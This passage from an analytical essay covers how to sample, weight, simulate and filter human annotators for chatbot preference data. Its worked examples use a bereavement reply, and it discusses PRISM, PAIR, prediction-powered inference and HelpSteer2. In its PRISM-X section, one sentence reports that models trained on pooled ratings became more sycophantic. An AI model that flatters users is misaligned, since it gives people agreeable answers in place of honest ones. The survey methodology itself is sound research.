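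The instructions clearly affected which topics people raised. When asked to talk about values, people wrote more prompts on relationships, job searches and religion. When asked for a controversial conversation, they wrote more on abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Without guidance, they wrote more on recipes, travel and popular culture. Only climate change came up about equally often under all three instructions.

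The mix of topics also changed which chatbots people preferred. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. A developer who relied on unguided prompts would get a fair picture of what people casually ask a chatbot, but relatively few prompts about religion or abortion. Changing the instructions would probably shift the mix of topics more than recruiting a more diverse sample would.

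Community Alignment also asked annotators to write prompts about their values, but it was more cautious with the prompts that many people judged. Llama generated these under instructions to avoid politics, physical health, and mental or emotional health, among other subjects. The instruction on mental or emotional health might well have excluded a request for comfort after a death. The part of the dataset that best shows how people disagree on the same prompt therefore avoids many of the subjects on which they are likely to disagree most.

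The third premise fails for datasets built in the usual way, but it should be cheaper to fix than the second, because rewording an instruction costs far less than recruiting people from random addresses. A developer could collect prompts from one group of annotators under all three of PRISM's instructions, then have a random selection of other annotators judge negatively correlated answers to those prompts. The developer would also need to record which instruction led to each prompt, because two-thirds of the prompts would come from people asked to discuss values or controversy, and those subjects are likely to make up a far smaller share of ordinary use.

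## Stratifying the sample and weighting it afterwards

Under the second premise, annotators can differ from the rest of the population as long as the developer can correct for the differences. Survey researchers have two standard ways to do this. They can stratify the sample by deciding in advance how many people to take from each subgroup, or stratum. They can also weight the results by adjusting, after collecting the data, how much each person's answers count.

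### Dividing a sample between strata

In stratified sampling, the researcher draws a separate random sample from each stratum. Under proportional allocation, each stratum has the same share of the sample as of the population. In the version of the bereavement case where 20% of the population is devout, a sample of 1,000 would include exactly 200 devout people, instead of 180 or 220 by chance. If a stratum has population share W and standard deviation S, then

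variance of the estimate = (sum of W × S² over all strata) / n

The variance of one judgement is 0.09 among the devout and 0.1275 among everyone else. The weighted average of the two is 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the population as a whole. The margin of error on the secular share therefore falls from ±2.8 points to ±2.1, the same as a simple random sample of 1,750 people would give.

Neyman allocation, another rule, takes more people from strata where opinion varies more:

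stratum's share of the sample = W × S / (sum of W × S over all strata)

The best allocation here would take 174 devout people instead of 200, because the devout mostly agree with each other, and it would narrow the margin of error by less than a hundredth of a point. Gains this small are common for choices between two answers, since the standard deviation only falls from 0.5 when opinion is evenly split to 0.3 when 90% agree. The best allocation also changes from item to item. The devout might agree about prayer but not about euthanasia, so proportional allocation is a better default for a dataset with thousands of items.

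Neither rule gives usable estimates for small minorities. A sample of 1,000 includes about 20 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population. If each answers once and they split evenly, the margin of error for the group is about ±22 points. Reducing it to ±5 takes about 384 members of the group, which would require a simple random sample of 19,200 people.

The alternative is to oversample the group and give its members less weight in the overall average. If half of the 1,000 people come from the 2% group and opinion varies equally in both strata, the design effect is

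1,000 × (0.02² / 500 + 0.98² / 500) = 1.92

The overall average is then only as accurate as one from a simple random sample of 520 people. Less extreme splits cost much less:

| People from the 2% group | People from the other 98% | Design effect on the overall average | Overall margin of error | Group's margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 1.00 | ±3.1 points | ±21.9 points |
| 100 | 900 | 1.07 | ±3.2 points | ±9.8 points |
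| 200 | 800 | 1.20 | ±3.4 points | ±6.9 points |
| 384 | 616 | 1.56 | ±3.9 points | ±5.0 points |
| 500 | 500 | 1.92 | ±4.3 points | ±4.4 points |

Taking 200 people from the group cuts its margin of error by two-thirds and adds only 0.3 points to the overall margin. But most populations have many small groups. Taking 200 people from each of two such groups raises the design effect to 1.54. Ten groups would need 2,000 people before the developer recruited anyone else, so a developer with a thousand annotators has to choose which minorities to learn about.

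### Quotas filled by volunteers

These formulas assume random selection within each stratum. Many projects instead use quotas, accepting whoever volunteers from each group until they reach a target number. For HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues recruited separately for 22 groups, such as Hispanic Americans and supporters of the British Green party, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each. This let them compare groups with similar precision. But all the participants came from Prolific, and a quota for people aged 55 and over doesn't make Prolific users that age typical of their age group.

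Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrowed a more elaborate method from citizens' assemblies. They set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They then drew a panel by lottery from the panels of PRISM annotators that met all the quotas, setting the odds so that the annotator least likely to be picked had as high a chance as possible. The largest workable panel had 145 of the 1,394 available annotators and came within 4.4 percentage points of every target.

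Only 56 of the 145 people were in the United States, with 27 in the United Kingdom and the rest elsewhere. Sana and colleagues describe this as a compromise that enlarged the pool. The compromise shows the limits of quotas, because a devout person in another country could take a place meant for a devout American. The lottery was random, but it drew only from people who had already joined Prolific and taken part in PRISM.

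### Which traits to use

Stratifying on a trait makes estimates more precise only if the trait helps predict preferences. Under proportional allocation, the design effect is 1 minus the share of the variance that the strata explain. Devoutness explains 43% of the variance in the bereavement case, but most real traits explain far less.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, estimated how well people's traits predicted their answers to 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. They used data on 14,000 people in 28 countries from the European Social Survey, which draws probability samples. On average, country explained about 6% of the variance in answers. Nine social and demographic traits, including age, gender, education and income, explained another 6%, and 21 questions about personal values explained a further 7%. The remaining 81%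 includes the effects of personal history, passing circumstances and measurement error. Stratifying on the nine traits would make a sample of 1,000 about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,060.

Demographics do little better at predicting how people judge text. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained a language model to predict individuals' ratings from different kinds of information about them. Adding demographics generally gave a small, statistically insignificant improvement. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology helped a lot. The results for PRISM, another of the datasets, were noisy because it had only about 8,000 ratings.

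Descriptions of people's values worked better. Sorensen and colleagues had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short profile of the values behind them, then grouped people with similar profiles. For ratings of whether chatbot conversations were toxic, two such groups predicted people's answers better than their country did. The groups differed mainly in their tolerance of offensive language and had similar demographic mixes. This comparison favours the profiles somewhat, because they came from the same person's ratings on the same task. The profiles are also hard to use for sampling. No census records how many people tolerate offensive language, so a developer would first have to ask a random sample screening questions.

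Sometimes an annotator's trait affects their ratings of only certain items. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed datasets of harmful language with a model that gave each annotator a personal baseline. In two of the datasets, no annotator trait had a clear effect of its own. But in one of them, hateful words had more influence on older annotators' ratings than on younger annotators', so an age imbalance would distort judgements of some comments more than others.

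A trait that explains little variance can still cause a large bias. Suppose a population consists of two equal-sized groups, and 62% of one group and 38% of the other prefer answer A. Group membership then explains only about 6% of the variance in answers. But if the first group makes up 70% of the annotators instead of 50%, the estimated support for A will be almost 5 points too high.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) gives a more extreme example. It analyzes tweets that people had checked for sexism and attributes 92% of the variance to differences between tweets, which leaves 8% for demographics and residual error. Yet the odds that annotators from Africa would label a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group.

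Developers should therefore record basic demographics, even though these predict individual preferences poorly. They should also ask about things closer to the values in dispute, such as religious practice and political ideology. The European Social Survey's questions on values could be useful because its probability samples show how common each answer is in the participating countries.

### What weighting costs

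If a sample has the wrong mix of people, the developer can give each person a post-stratification weight:

weight = stratum's share of the population / stratum's share of the sample

Suppose people over 60 make up 30% of the population but only 15% of 1,000 annotators. On the bereavement item, 56% of people over 60 prefer the secular reply, compared with 76% of younger people. The true share is 70%, but the unweighted sample gives 73%. Each older annotator gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.15 = 2, and each younger one gets 0.70 / 0.85 = 0.82, which brings the estimate back to 70%. If the developer multiplies each comparison's training loss by the annotator's weight, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap also falls, from 0.99 to 0.85.

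Weighting increases the variance because the estimate depends more heavily on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the cost:

design effect = n × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)²

In this example, the formula gives 0.15 × 2² + 0.85 × 0.82² = 1.18, so the 1,000 annotators provide as much information as about 850 equally weighted ones. Sarig and colleagues explain that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to people's answers. Removing a 3-point bias easily justifies the extra variance here, but with fewer than about 40 annotators, the extra variance would do more harm than the bias.

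Weighting and repeated judgements both reduce precision. If each of the 1,000 annotators makes 10 judgements and the intraclass correlation is 0.1, the design effect from repetition is 1.9. Multiplying this by the design effect from weighting gives 2.24, so the 10,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 4,470 independent ones.

A sample can have a low design effect and still represent a small group poorly. If only two of the 1,000 annotators belong to a group that makes up 2% of the population, each gets a weight of 10. The overall design effect is still only 1.16, but everything the dataset contains about the group comes from two people. If nobody in the sample belongs to the group, weighting cannot correct for its absence.

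When a developer weights on several traits at once, combinations such as older, devout and university-educated may contain very few annotators. Sarig and colleagues describe a common alternative called raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population on one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all the totals are close to the population's. Raking needs only the population totals for each trait, but it doesn't ensure that combinations of traits have the right shares.

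### Weighting a training set

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested whether weighting improves a trained model. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies judgements instead of changing the training loss:

1. Calculate a post-stratification weight for each annotator.
2. Multiply all the weights by the same constant, so that they round to useful whole numbers.
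3. Round each weight, and include that annotator's judgements that many times.

Eckman and colleagues started from 3,000 tweets labelled for offensive language and hate speech. They took 12 labels for each tweet and calculated p, the share that were "offensive". They then simulated a population in which half the people are lenient and half are strict. A lenient person labels the tweet offensive with probability p − β and a strict person with probability p + β, both kept between 0 and 1. They varied β from 0.05 to 0.30 and built four training sets. The last column shows the expected share of "offensive" labels for a tweet with p = 0.7 when β is 0.3.

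| Training set | Lenient labels per tweet | Strict labels per tweet | Share labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 70% |
| Unbalanced, 9 labels | 6 | 3 | 60% |
| Unbalanced, 12 labels | 9 | 3 | 55% |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each included twice | 70% |

In the unbalanced set with nine labels, lenient annotators have a weight of 0.50 / 0.67 = 0.75 and strict annotators have a weight of 0.50 / 0.33 = 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR includes each strict label twice.

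The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each set. They measured calibration as the average difference between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of annotators who said it was. The model trained on the PAIR set was about as well calibrated as the one trained on representative data, whatever the value of β. Models trained on the unbalanced sets were less well calibrated, and their calibration errors grew with β.

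The models' F1 scores, which measure how accurately they sort tweets into offensive and inoffensive, hardly differed. This is because the shares in the table (70%, 60% and 55%) are all majorities, so a model that learned any of them would call the tweet offensive. The same can happen with reward models. On the bereavement item, one trained on a 70% secular sample and one trained on an 85% secular sample would both pick the secular reply, so counting correct picks would not reveal the difference.

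The results for hate speech were unclear. Only about 17% of labels were positive, and PAIR didn't improve calibration or F1. For β between 0.10 and 0.20, the model trained on representative data was the worst calibrated. Eckman and colleagues suggest that the rarity of hate speech and the design of the simulation explain this, and a simple calculation supports them. If nobody originally called a tweet hateful, lenient annotators have no positive labels to remove, but strict ones label it hateful with probability β. At β = 0.2, the representative set would contain 10% positive labels and the unbalanced sets 5% to 7%, so the unbalanced sets would be closer to the original zero. PAIR did seem to help on tweets where opinion was fairly evenly divided.

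PAIR's copies add no new information. Six labels with a weight of 1 and three with a weight of 2 have a total weight of twelve, but by Kish's formula they are equivalent to only eight equally weighted labels. The simulation was also an easy test, because the strata accounted for all the systematic differences between annotators. It shows that weighting can work when the developer knows exactly which trait matters.

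To test weighting on real preferences, Sana and colleagues weighted each PRISM annotator by the chance of being selected in their lottery and used those weights to train Llama models with direct preference optimization (DPO). A language model judged the models' answers against the principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write for Collective Constitutional AI. For the largest Llama model, the weighted version beat an unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons. A version trained only on the panel of 145 beat the unweighted one in 61.8%, although the panel supplied 5,737 of the 57,750 training comparisons.

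Sana and colleagues conclude that recruiting a representative group is better than correcting the data later. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because they also chose the panel after PRISM had collected the data. They also prove that weighting gives the same training objective as averaging over all the panels the lottery could draw. The panel's advantage may therefore come from the particular 145 people selected, or from the training. All the models had the same number of updates, so training went through the panel's comparisons about 20 times and the full dataset only twice. The panel still came first when the researchers shortened its training, but they tested only one panel. Testing several more would show how much the result depended on which people were drawn.

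### Using a model to fill in small groups

Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) lets researchers weight on many traits without relying entirely on the few people with each combination of traits. *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes two steps. The researcher first fits a model that predicts people's answers from their traits, and uses it to estimate the average answer for every combination. The researcher then averages these estimates, weighting each combination by its share of the population.

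One analysis in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) divides people by gender, four age groups, three levels of education and US state. With 50 states, that makes 1,200 combinations, more than the number of people in a typical poll. The model therefore pulls estimates for small groups towards values predicted from the rest of the data.

This reduces random error but can hide minorities with unusual views. Suppose 70% of the population prefers the secular reply, but only 10% of the 20 annotators from a small group do. If the model has no other information about the group and assumes groups differ by about 10 points, a simple version would estimate the group's share at about 41%. With 200 annotators from the group and the same 10% preference, the estimate would be 16%. MRP works best when the model includes a trait that explains why the group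 differs, such as religious practice. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) reports that the choice of traits matters more than the choice of model.

MRP usually also requires census figures for every combination of traits. Petrova and colleagues avoided this in HUMAINE with a simpler model. They gave each chatbot an overall score plus separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, then averaged the adjustments using population shares. Because the adjustments are added together, the model needs only the totals for each trait, but it can't represent a preference found only among, say, older Asian voters.

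### When the people in a stratum are not typical

All these corrections assume that, within a stratum, people who answered resemble those who didn't. Sarig and colleagues state formally that, once the researcher knows a person's traits, the person's chance of responding must not depend on the answer they would give. Every kind of person must also have some chance of taking part.

In the bereavement case, suppose that only 5% of annotators are devout instead of 20%, and that devout people who sign up for online work are unusually comfortable with secular chatbots. Of the devout annotators, 40% prefer the secular reply, compared with 10% of all devout people. The other annotators are typical of everyone who isn't devout.

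| | Secular share among the devout | Secular share overall |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | 10% | 70% |
| Annotators, unweighted | 40% | 83% |
| Annotators, weighted by devoutness | 40% | 76% |

Weighting removes about half of the overall error, but the estimate for the devout is still 30 points too high. Recruiting more devout annotators from the same platform would make that wrong figure look more precise. PAIR would copy their judgements, and MRP would apply those judgements to devout people who never joined the platform.

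The *Literary Digest* poll had the same problem. The magazine could have weighted its replies by income, but if people who disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply at every income level, the result would still have favoured Landon.

A developer can't test the assumption directly, because the people who could disprove it are missing from the data. But it can ask annotators some questions from a high-quality probability survey, such as how often they pray, and leave the answers out of the weighting. If the annotators still pray much less often than the population after weighting, the weights have failed on a matter closely related to the bereavement item. A match would be encouraging, but devout people who use chatbots might still want different things from a chatbot than devout people who don't.

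## Adding simulated respondents to a small human sample

Weighting can't supply the views of people who never joined the platform, and recruiting them is expensive. A proposed cheaper alternative is to have a language model answer for them. The developer writes a prompt describing a person, such as a 67-year-old widow who goes to church every week, adds the two replies to the bereaved woman, and asks the model which reply this person would choose. Repeating this for thousands of imaginary people takes minutes.

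Using language models to simulate survey respondents became popular in 2023. According to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), Argyle and colleagues gave a model the backgrounds of real survey participants and reported that these "silicon samples" reproduced the answers of subgroups. Later work found that simulated answers could match human averages but varied less than human answers.

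Treating simulated answers as real ones can make an estimate seem much more reliable than it is. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) tested this on 33 survey questions from 2020, using ratings simulated by GPT-3.5. The estimated ranges should have contained the true average about 85% of the time, but they did so for only 3% of the questions. GPT-3.5 is very old, but adding answers from any biased simulator only narrows the range around the wrong value, just as adding answers from a biased pool of annotators does.

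### Correcting the predictions

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human answers to correct the model. It needs n people who have answered the question and a much larger number, N, whose traits the developer knows but who haven't answered it. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both groups, and then

estimate = average prediction for the N people + average of (answer − prediction) for the n people

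The second term measures how far off the model was on people whose real answers are available. If it overestimates support for the secular reply by 10 points on average, the correction subtracts 10 points. When both groups are random samples of the same population, the predictions cancel out on average and leave the true share, however biased the model is. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the variance:

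variance ≈ variance of predictions / N + variance of (answer − prediction) / n

With millions of people in the larger group, the first term almost vanishes. The human sample then only has to estimate the part of the answers that the model can't predict. If well-calibrated predictions remove a share R² of the variance,

effective sample size ≈ n / (1 − R²)

If the simulated answers remove half the variance, 1,000 human answers give an estimate as precise as 1,000 / 0.5 = 2,000 human answers would alone. If the larger group has only 10,000 people, the equivalent number is about 1,820.

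Even a crude stereotype can improve the estimate. Suppose a model predicts that every devout person wants the prayer and everyone else wants the secular reply, which makes its average prediction 80% secular. In a typical random sample of 1,000 people, it predicts 800 secular choices but only 700 people make one, so the correction lowers the estimate to 70%. The variance falls from 0.21 to 0.13, so the 1,000 answers give an estimate as precise as about 1,600 would without the model. A model that predicted the true rate for each group would raise this to 1,750, the same gain as stratifying on devoutness, because it uses no other information about each person.

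Poor predictions can also add variance. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of PPI that multiplies every prediction by a constant, λ. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as an estimate from the human answers alone.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to direct preference optimization (DPO). The method calculates the training loss on many comparisons judged by an AI model, then adjusts it by the average difference between the loss with human labels and the loss with AI labels on a smaller set that people have judged. In tests on summarization, dialogue and generating text with a given sentiment, this came close to training on all the available clean labels. In some of these tests, however, another model provided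 the labels in place of people.

### The correction inherits selection bias

PPI adjusts the model's predictions to match the human sample, even when the sample is biased and the predictions are correct. In the earlier case, 40% of devout annotators prefer the secular reply, compared with 10% of all devout people. Suppose the developer weights the annotators so that 20% are devout, and has a model that predicts the right rates for the whole population. The average prediction is 70%, which is correct. But the devout annotators choose the secular reply 30 points more often than predicted, so the correction adds 0.20 × 30 = 6 points and raises the estimate to 76%.

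Weighting alone also gave 76%. PPI changed a correct prediction to that same wrong answer and gave it a narrower margin of error. PPI can make estimates from a good sample more precise, but Wei and Zhu state that it doesn't by itself correct nonresponse or coverage bias that the survey weights miss.

### How many people a simulator is worth

Wei and Zhu tested PPI on 83 questions from two large American surveys, one mostly about opinions and the other about health. They used over three million census records for the larger group. They compared language models with ordinary statistical models trained on people's answers.

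| Source of predictions | Work done by 1,000 human answers |
|---|---|
| Hypothetical model that removes half the variance | 2,000 |
| Statistical model, best-predicted health questions | about 1,350 |
| Statistical model, average health question | 1,122 |
| Statistical model, average opinion question | 1,075 |
| Best language model, average health question | 1,026 |
| Best language model, average opinion question | 1,028 |

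The gains are small because traits such as age, education and income explain little of what people think, as Suchecki and Florès also found. The census records did not include religion. One advantage of language models for preference data is that they need no earlier answers to the same question. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 answers, and no developer has 1,000 answers to each new prompt.

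That study did not use the strongest language models available. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. They asked each model to estimate the share of people choosing each option. They counted a model as worth r respondents if its average squared error matched that of an estimate from r randomly chosen people. The models were worth 6 to 23 respondents on 961 older survey questions, and 7 to 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training. Having a model play 16 separate people was not consistently more accurate than asking it for the shares.

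The best way to combine n real respondents with such a model is to count its prediction as r extra people, which gives an estimate worth n + r people. A simulator worth 23 people adds almost nothing to a sample of 1,000, but it would contribute nearly nine-tenths of the estimate when combined with the three judgements that annotation projects typically collect per item. That would reduce the average error across many items, but the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and three annotators are too few to identify those items.

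Adding more models barely helps, because they mostly make the same mistakes. All 16 together were worth 25 respondents on the older surveys. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time. The best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents on Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and a collection of global opinion questions, so simulation was weakest for some of the populations that annotation projects also tend to miss.

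### Common answers and rare ones

A simulator can predict a population's average answer correctly while getting most individuals' answers wrong. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) checked both kinds of prediction against LISS, a long-running panel of Dutch households recruited by probability sampling. One task was to predict answers to the panel's regular questionnaires, and the other was to predict answers to one-off surveys. For each task, they chose 500 people, stratified by gender, age and type of household. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted these people's answers from 2023 onwards, using only earlier information about them.

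The prompts ranged from 34 background facts to a written profile plus the person's most relevant past answers. On the regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 matched 48% of answers with no information about the person, 51% with the background facts and 53% with the fullest prompts. The overall distribution of answers improved much more, with its distance from the human distribution falling from 0.53 to 0.31, where zero means identical.

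The personas came closest to the human distributions on family, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity, which people's earlier answers often reveal. They did worse on personality, leisure and social life. Accuracy was similar across genders, age groups and household types, but much lower for people who gave unusual answers and for questions that divided the panel. The personas also mostly failed to reproduce which respondents resembled one another across many questions. Within each stratum, Jia and colleagues picked the people with the most recorded answers, so the models probably had more information about them than they would have about most people.

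Simulated respondents would help a preference dataset most on rare views and divisive questions, where these personas were least reliable. The religion result is mildly encouraging for the bereavement item, but it is easier to predict whether someone prays from what she said about prayer last year than to predict what she wants a chatbot to say to a stranger.

### Flattening and stereotypes

Simulators distort differences between people in two ways, which *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) describes as opposites. Flattening makes people who disagree look too similar. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that simulated answers were often nearly the same for demographic groups whose human members answered quite differently. Caricature exaggerates the typical differences between groups.

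Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured caricature in four models, from a small Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one. None of the four predicted individual Americans' answers better than a table listing the most common answer for each demographic group. On questions about values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the comparison method.

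Both distortions can occur at once. The crude model that predicts every devout person prefers the prayer and everyone else prefers the secular reply exaggerates the gap between the groups and removes all disagreement within them. In the target population, 18% of people are devout and want the prayer, and another 12% want it but aren't devout. The model omits this second group, which is two-fifths of those who want the prayer. PPI would correct the overall share of people who want the prayer, but a reward model trained on the uncorrected answers would learn that only devout people want religious comfort.

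Newer models estimate a group's opinions better when they are given real data. Bang and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to estimate poll results for 20 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as age, party and ideology. Without any poll data, its estimates were as accurate as polling 27 members of the group. When the prompt included the poll's overall result, they were as accurate as polling 163. Using the overall result as the estimate for every group was as accurate as polling 15. All these polls came from one American pollster and were largely political, and there is much more public evidence about how Democrats and Republicans differ than about how religious minorities want a chatbot to talk about death.

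### PRISM-X and its simulated twins

The most direct test on chatbot preferences is *PRISM-X*. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after the original study, to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second had DPO training on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third had similar training but also learned a separate code for each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

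Participants rated the personalised model 5.8 points out of 100 above the ordinary one, and the model trained on pooled ratings 4.3 points above it. They rated the prompted model 3.6 points below the ordinary one, partly because its answers were shorter. Personalisation therefore added only about 1.5 points over training on pooled ratings, which suggests that these participants shared many preferences about how a chatbot should answer. Some of these shared preferences were for length and flattery. The two trained models wrote longer answers and were more sycophantic, and length accounted for much of the pooled model's advantage.

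Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics, values and stated wishes for AI. In one version, it read the participant's own conversations and then ranked the models. In the other, it held new conversations before ranking the models. As an upper bound, the researchers checked how well participants' rankings matched their own ratings.

| Source of the ranking | Picked the participant's favourite | Agreement with the full ranking (1 = identical, 0 = chance) |
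|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's | 40% | 0.22 |
| The participant's own ratings | 69% | 0.57 |

GPT-4o matched the participants' overall ranking of the four models when it held its own conversations, but swapped the top two when it read the participants' conversations. Ordering four models is a fairly easy test. The rankings might have satisfied a developer who only wanted to know which model was most popular, but training on GPT-4o's individual choices would have meant training mostly on errors.

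Many of those errors came from the order in which the models appeared. After its own conversations, GPT-4o preferred the first model listed 45% of the time and the last 7%, while people chose those positions 24% and 29% of the time. Its conversations were also far more alike than people's. They tended to be about subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, and only the human participants brought up abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and immigration to the UK. Simulated users would therefore worsen the shortage of prompts on divisive subjects. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues expect more advanced methods to do better.

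### Pretesting and deciding whom to ask

The strongest case for simulated respondents is in pre-testing survey questions, a more modest use than replacing annotators. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used them to compare draft questions for a survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county. They built 1,271 simulated residents from the previous year's answers and registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them, so the model could not have memorised the results.

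The predicted ranking of the questions by average answer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the ranking from 1,161 real residents. The correlation was 0.88 for the gap between city and county residents and 0.68 for the gap between Black and white residents. The simulation failed on the gap between conservatives and liberals (0.08), although the two groups differed so little on these local questions that random halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.35. It also failed the preregistered test of predicting which questions would produce the most varied answers (0.31).

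That last failure is a problem for a developer who wants to find divisive items. It may matter less when respondents choose between two answers, because the share choosing each one then determines the variance. Developers could still use simulation to screen thousands of draft items cheaply, if people judge a random sample of the rejected items to show what the screening misses.

Simulation could also help a developer decide how many people should answer each survey question. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) gives the example of a survey that asks whether people would pay more for an oat-milk latte and whether governments should ban gas stoves. If a model tracks individual differences on the latte question but not on the stove question, the stove question needs more human respondents. But nobody knows how well the model does on a new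 question until some people have answered it, so the developer needs a small human pilot.

Filling in unasked questions entirely with simulated answers is a poorer use of the budget than asking every respondent every question and adding simulated answers. Bang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a budget that allowed an average of 50 interviews per question. Asking 50 people every question and adding Claude Fable 5.2's predictions was equivalent to having 81 respondents per question. Asking 100 people half the questions, and giving the model their answers to help it predict the rest, was equivalent to having 72.

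### A simulated person has not been consulted

Better models could remove many of these errors, but they would not resolve the objection that simulated respondents have no authority to make decisions for a community. An accurate prediction is as good as an interview if annotators only supply evidence about the community's views. But if annotators decide how the chatbot should behave, a prediction shouldn't count as a vote, because the devout widow described in the prompt never had a chance to cast one.

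Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. They want the people concerned to help choose the scenarios, check the model against their own experience, and have a formal chance to contest how others interpret the results. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that institutions may prefer simulation because real participation is slower, more expensive or more likely to produce resistance.

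A random sample also leaves most people unconsulted, but it gives everyone in the population a chance of selection, and the people selected can answer in ways that nobody expected.

Using a panel as evidence about the population and giving it the authority to decide can lead to different decisions, even when the statistics are sound. Suppose a random panel of 1,000 people votes 505 to 495 for the prayer on some item. By chance, 22% of the panel is devout, compared with 20% of the population, and a model predicts that support for the prayer is 50 points higher among the devout than among everyone else. PPI therefore lowers the estimate by one point, to 49.5%, which is the better figure for the population. But if the panel had the authority to decide, the prayer won, and the adjustment overturns that result.

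## What is gained and lost by curating for quality and agreement

Developers rarely train on every judgement they collect. They discard annotators who seem careless, items that seem confusing and votes that conflict with the others. Some of the best results from small preference datasets came after heavy filtering of this kind. The fourth premise is that such filtering removes noise but keeps differences in values, so the filtered dataset represents people as well as the original did.

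### HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from the chip maker Nvidia, is one of the clearest successes for a small dataset. It contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each, and most of the prompts came from ChatGPT users who had chosen to share them. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nvidia then trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on this dataset and on three older ones, and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. That benchmark has 2,985 prompts, each with one answer marked as better, and a reward model is right when it gives that answer the higher score.

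| Training data | Size | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | about 10,000 pairs of answers | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | over 160,000 messages | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| Anthropic HH | over 160,000 comparisons | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer (the first version) | over 37,000 rated answers | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

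HH has about 15 times as many comparisons as HelpSteer2, but the model trained on it scored 15 points lower. The HH model did better only on ordinary chat, where one answer is good and the other bad. The HelpSteer2 model's biggest advantages were in reasoning (maths and code) and in hard chat, where both answers are decent.

Nvidia also used the HelpSteer2 reward model to train chatbots. On each of four tests, at least one roughly matched or beat Meta's chatbot version of Llama 3, which Meta had trained on 10 million examples. Nvidia used only 10,000 comparisons and 100,000 example conversations, although a larger Nvidia model helped write most of those conversations.

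Nvidia and its vendor, Scale AI, threw out about half of all the annotations. At least three people rated each answer, and if their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. Nvidia kept only the three ratings that agreed most. Scale AI removed annotators whom it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others. Nvidia then dropped the samples on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the total.

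These results don't isolate the effect of filtering. HelpSteer2's answers came from stronger models than the answers in the older datasets. Wang and colleagues also partly credit their training method, which predicts all five ratings instead of only which answer was preferred, and they searched for the weights that best combined those ratings into one score. Better answers, richer labels and careful filtering probably all helped.

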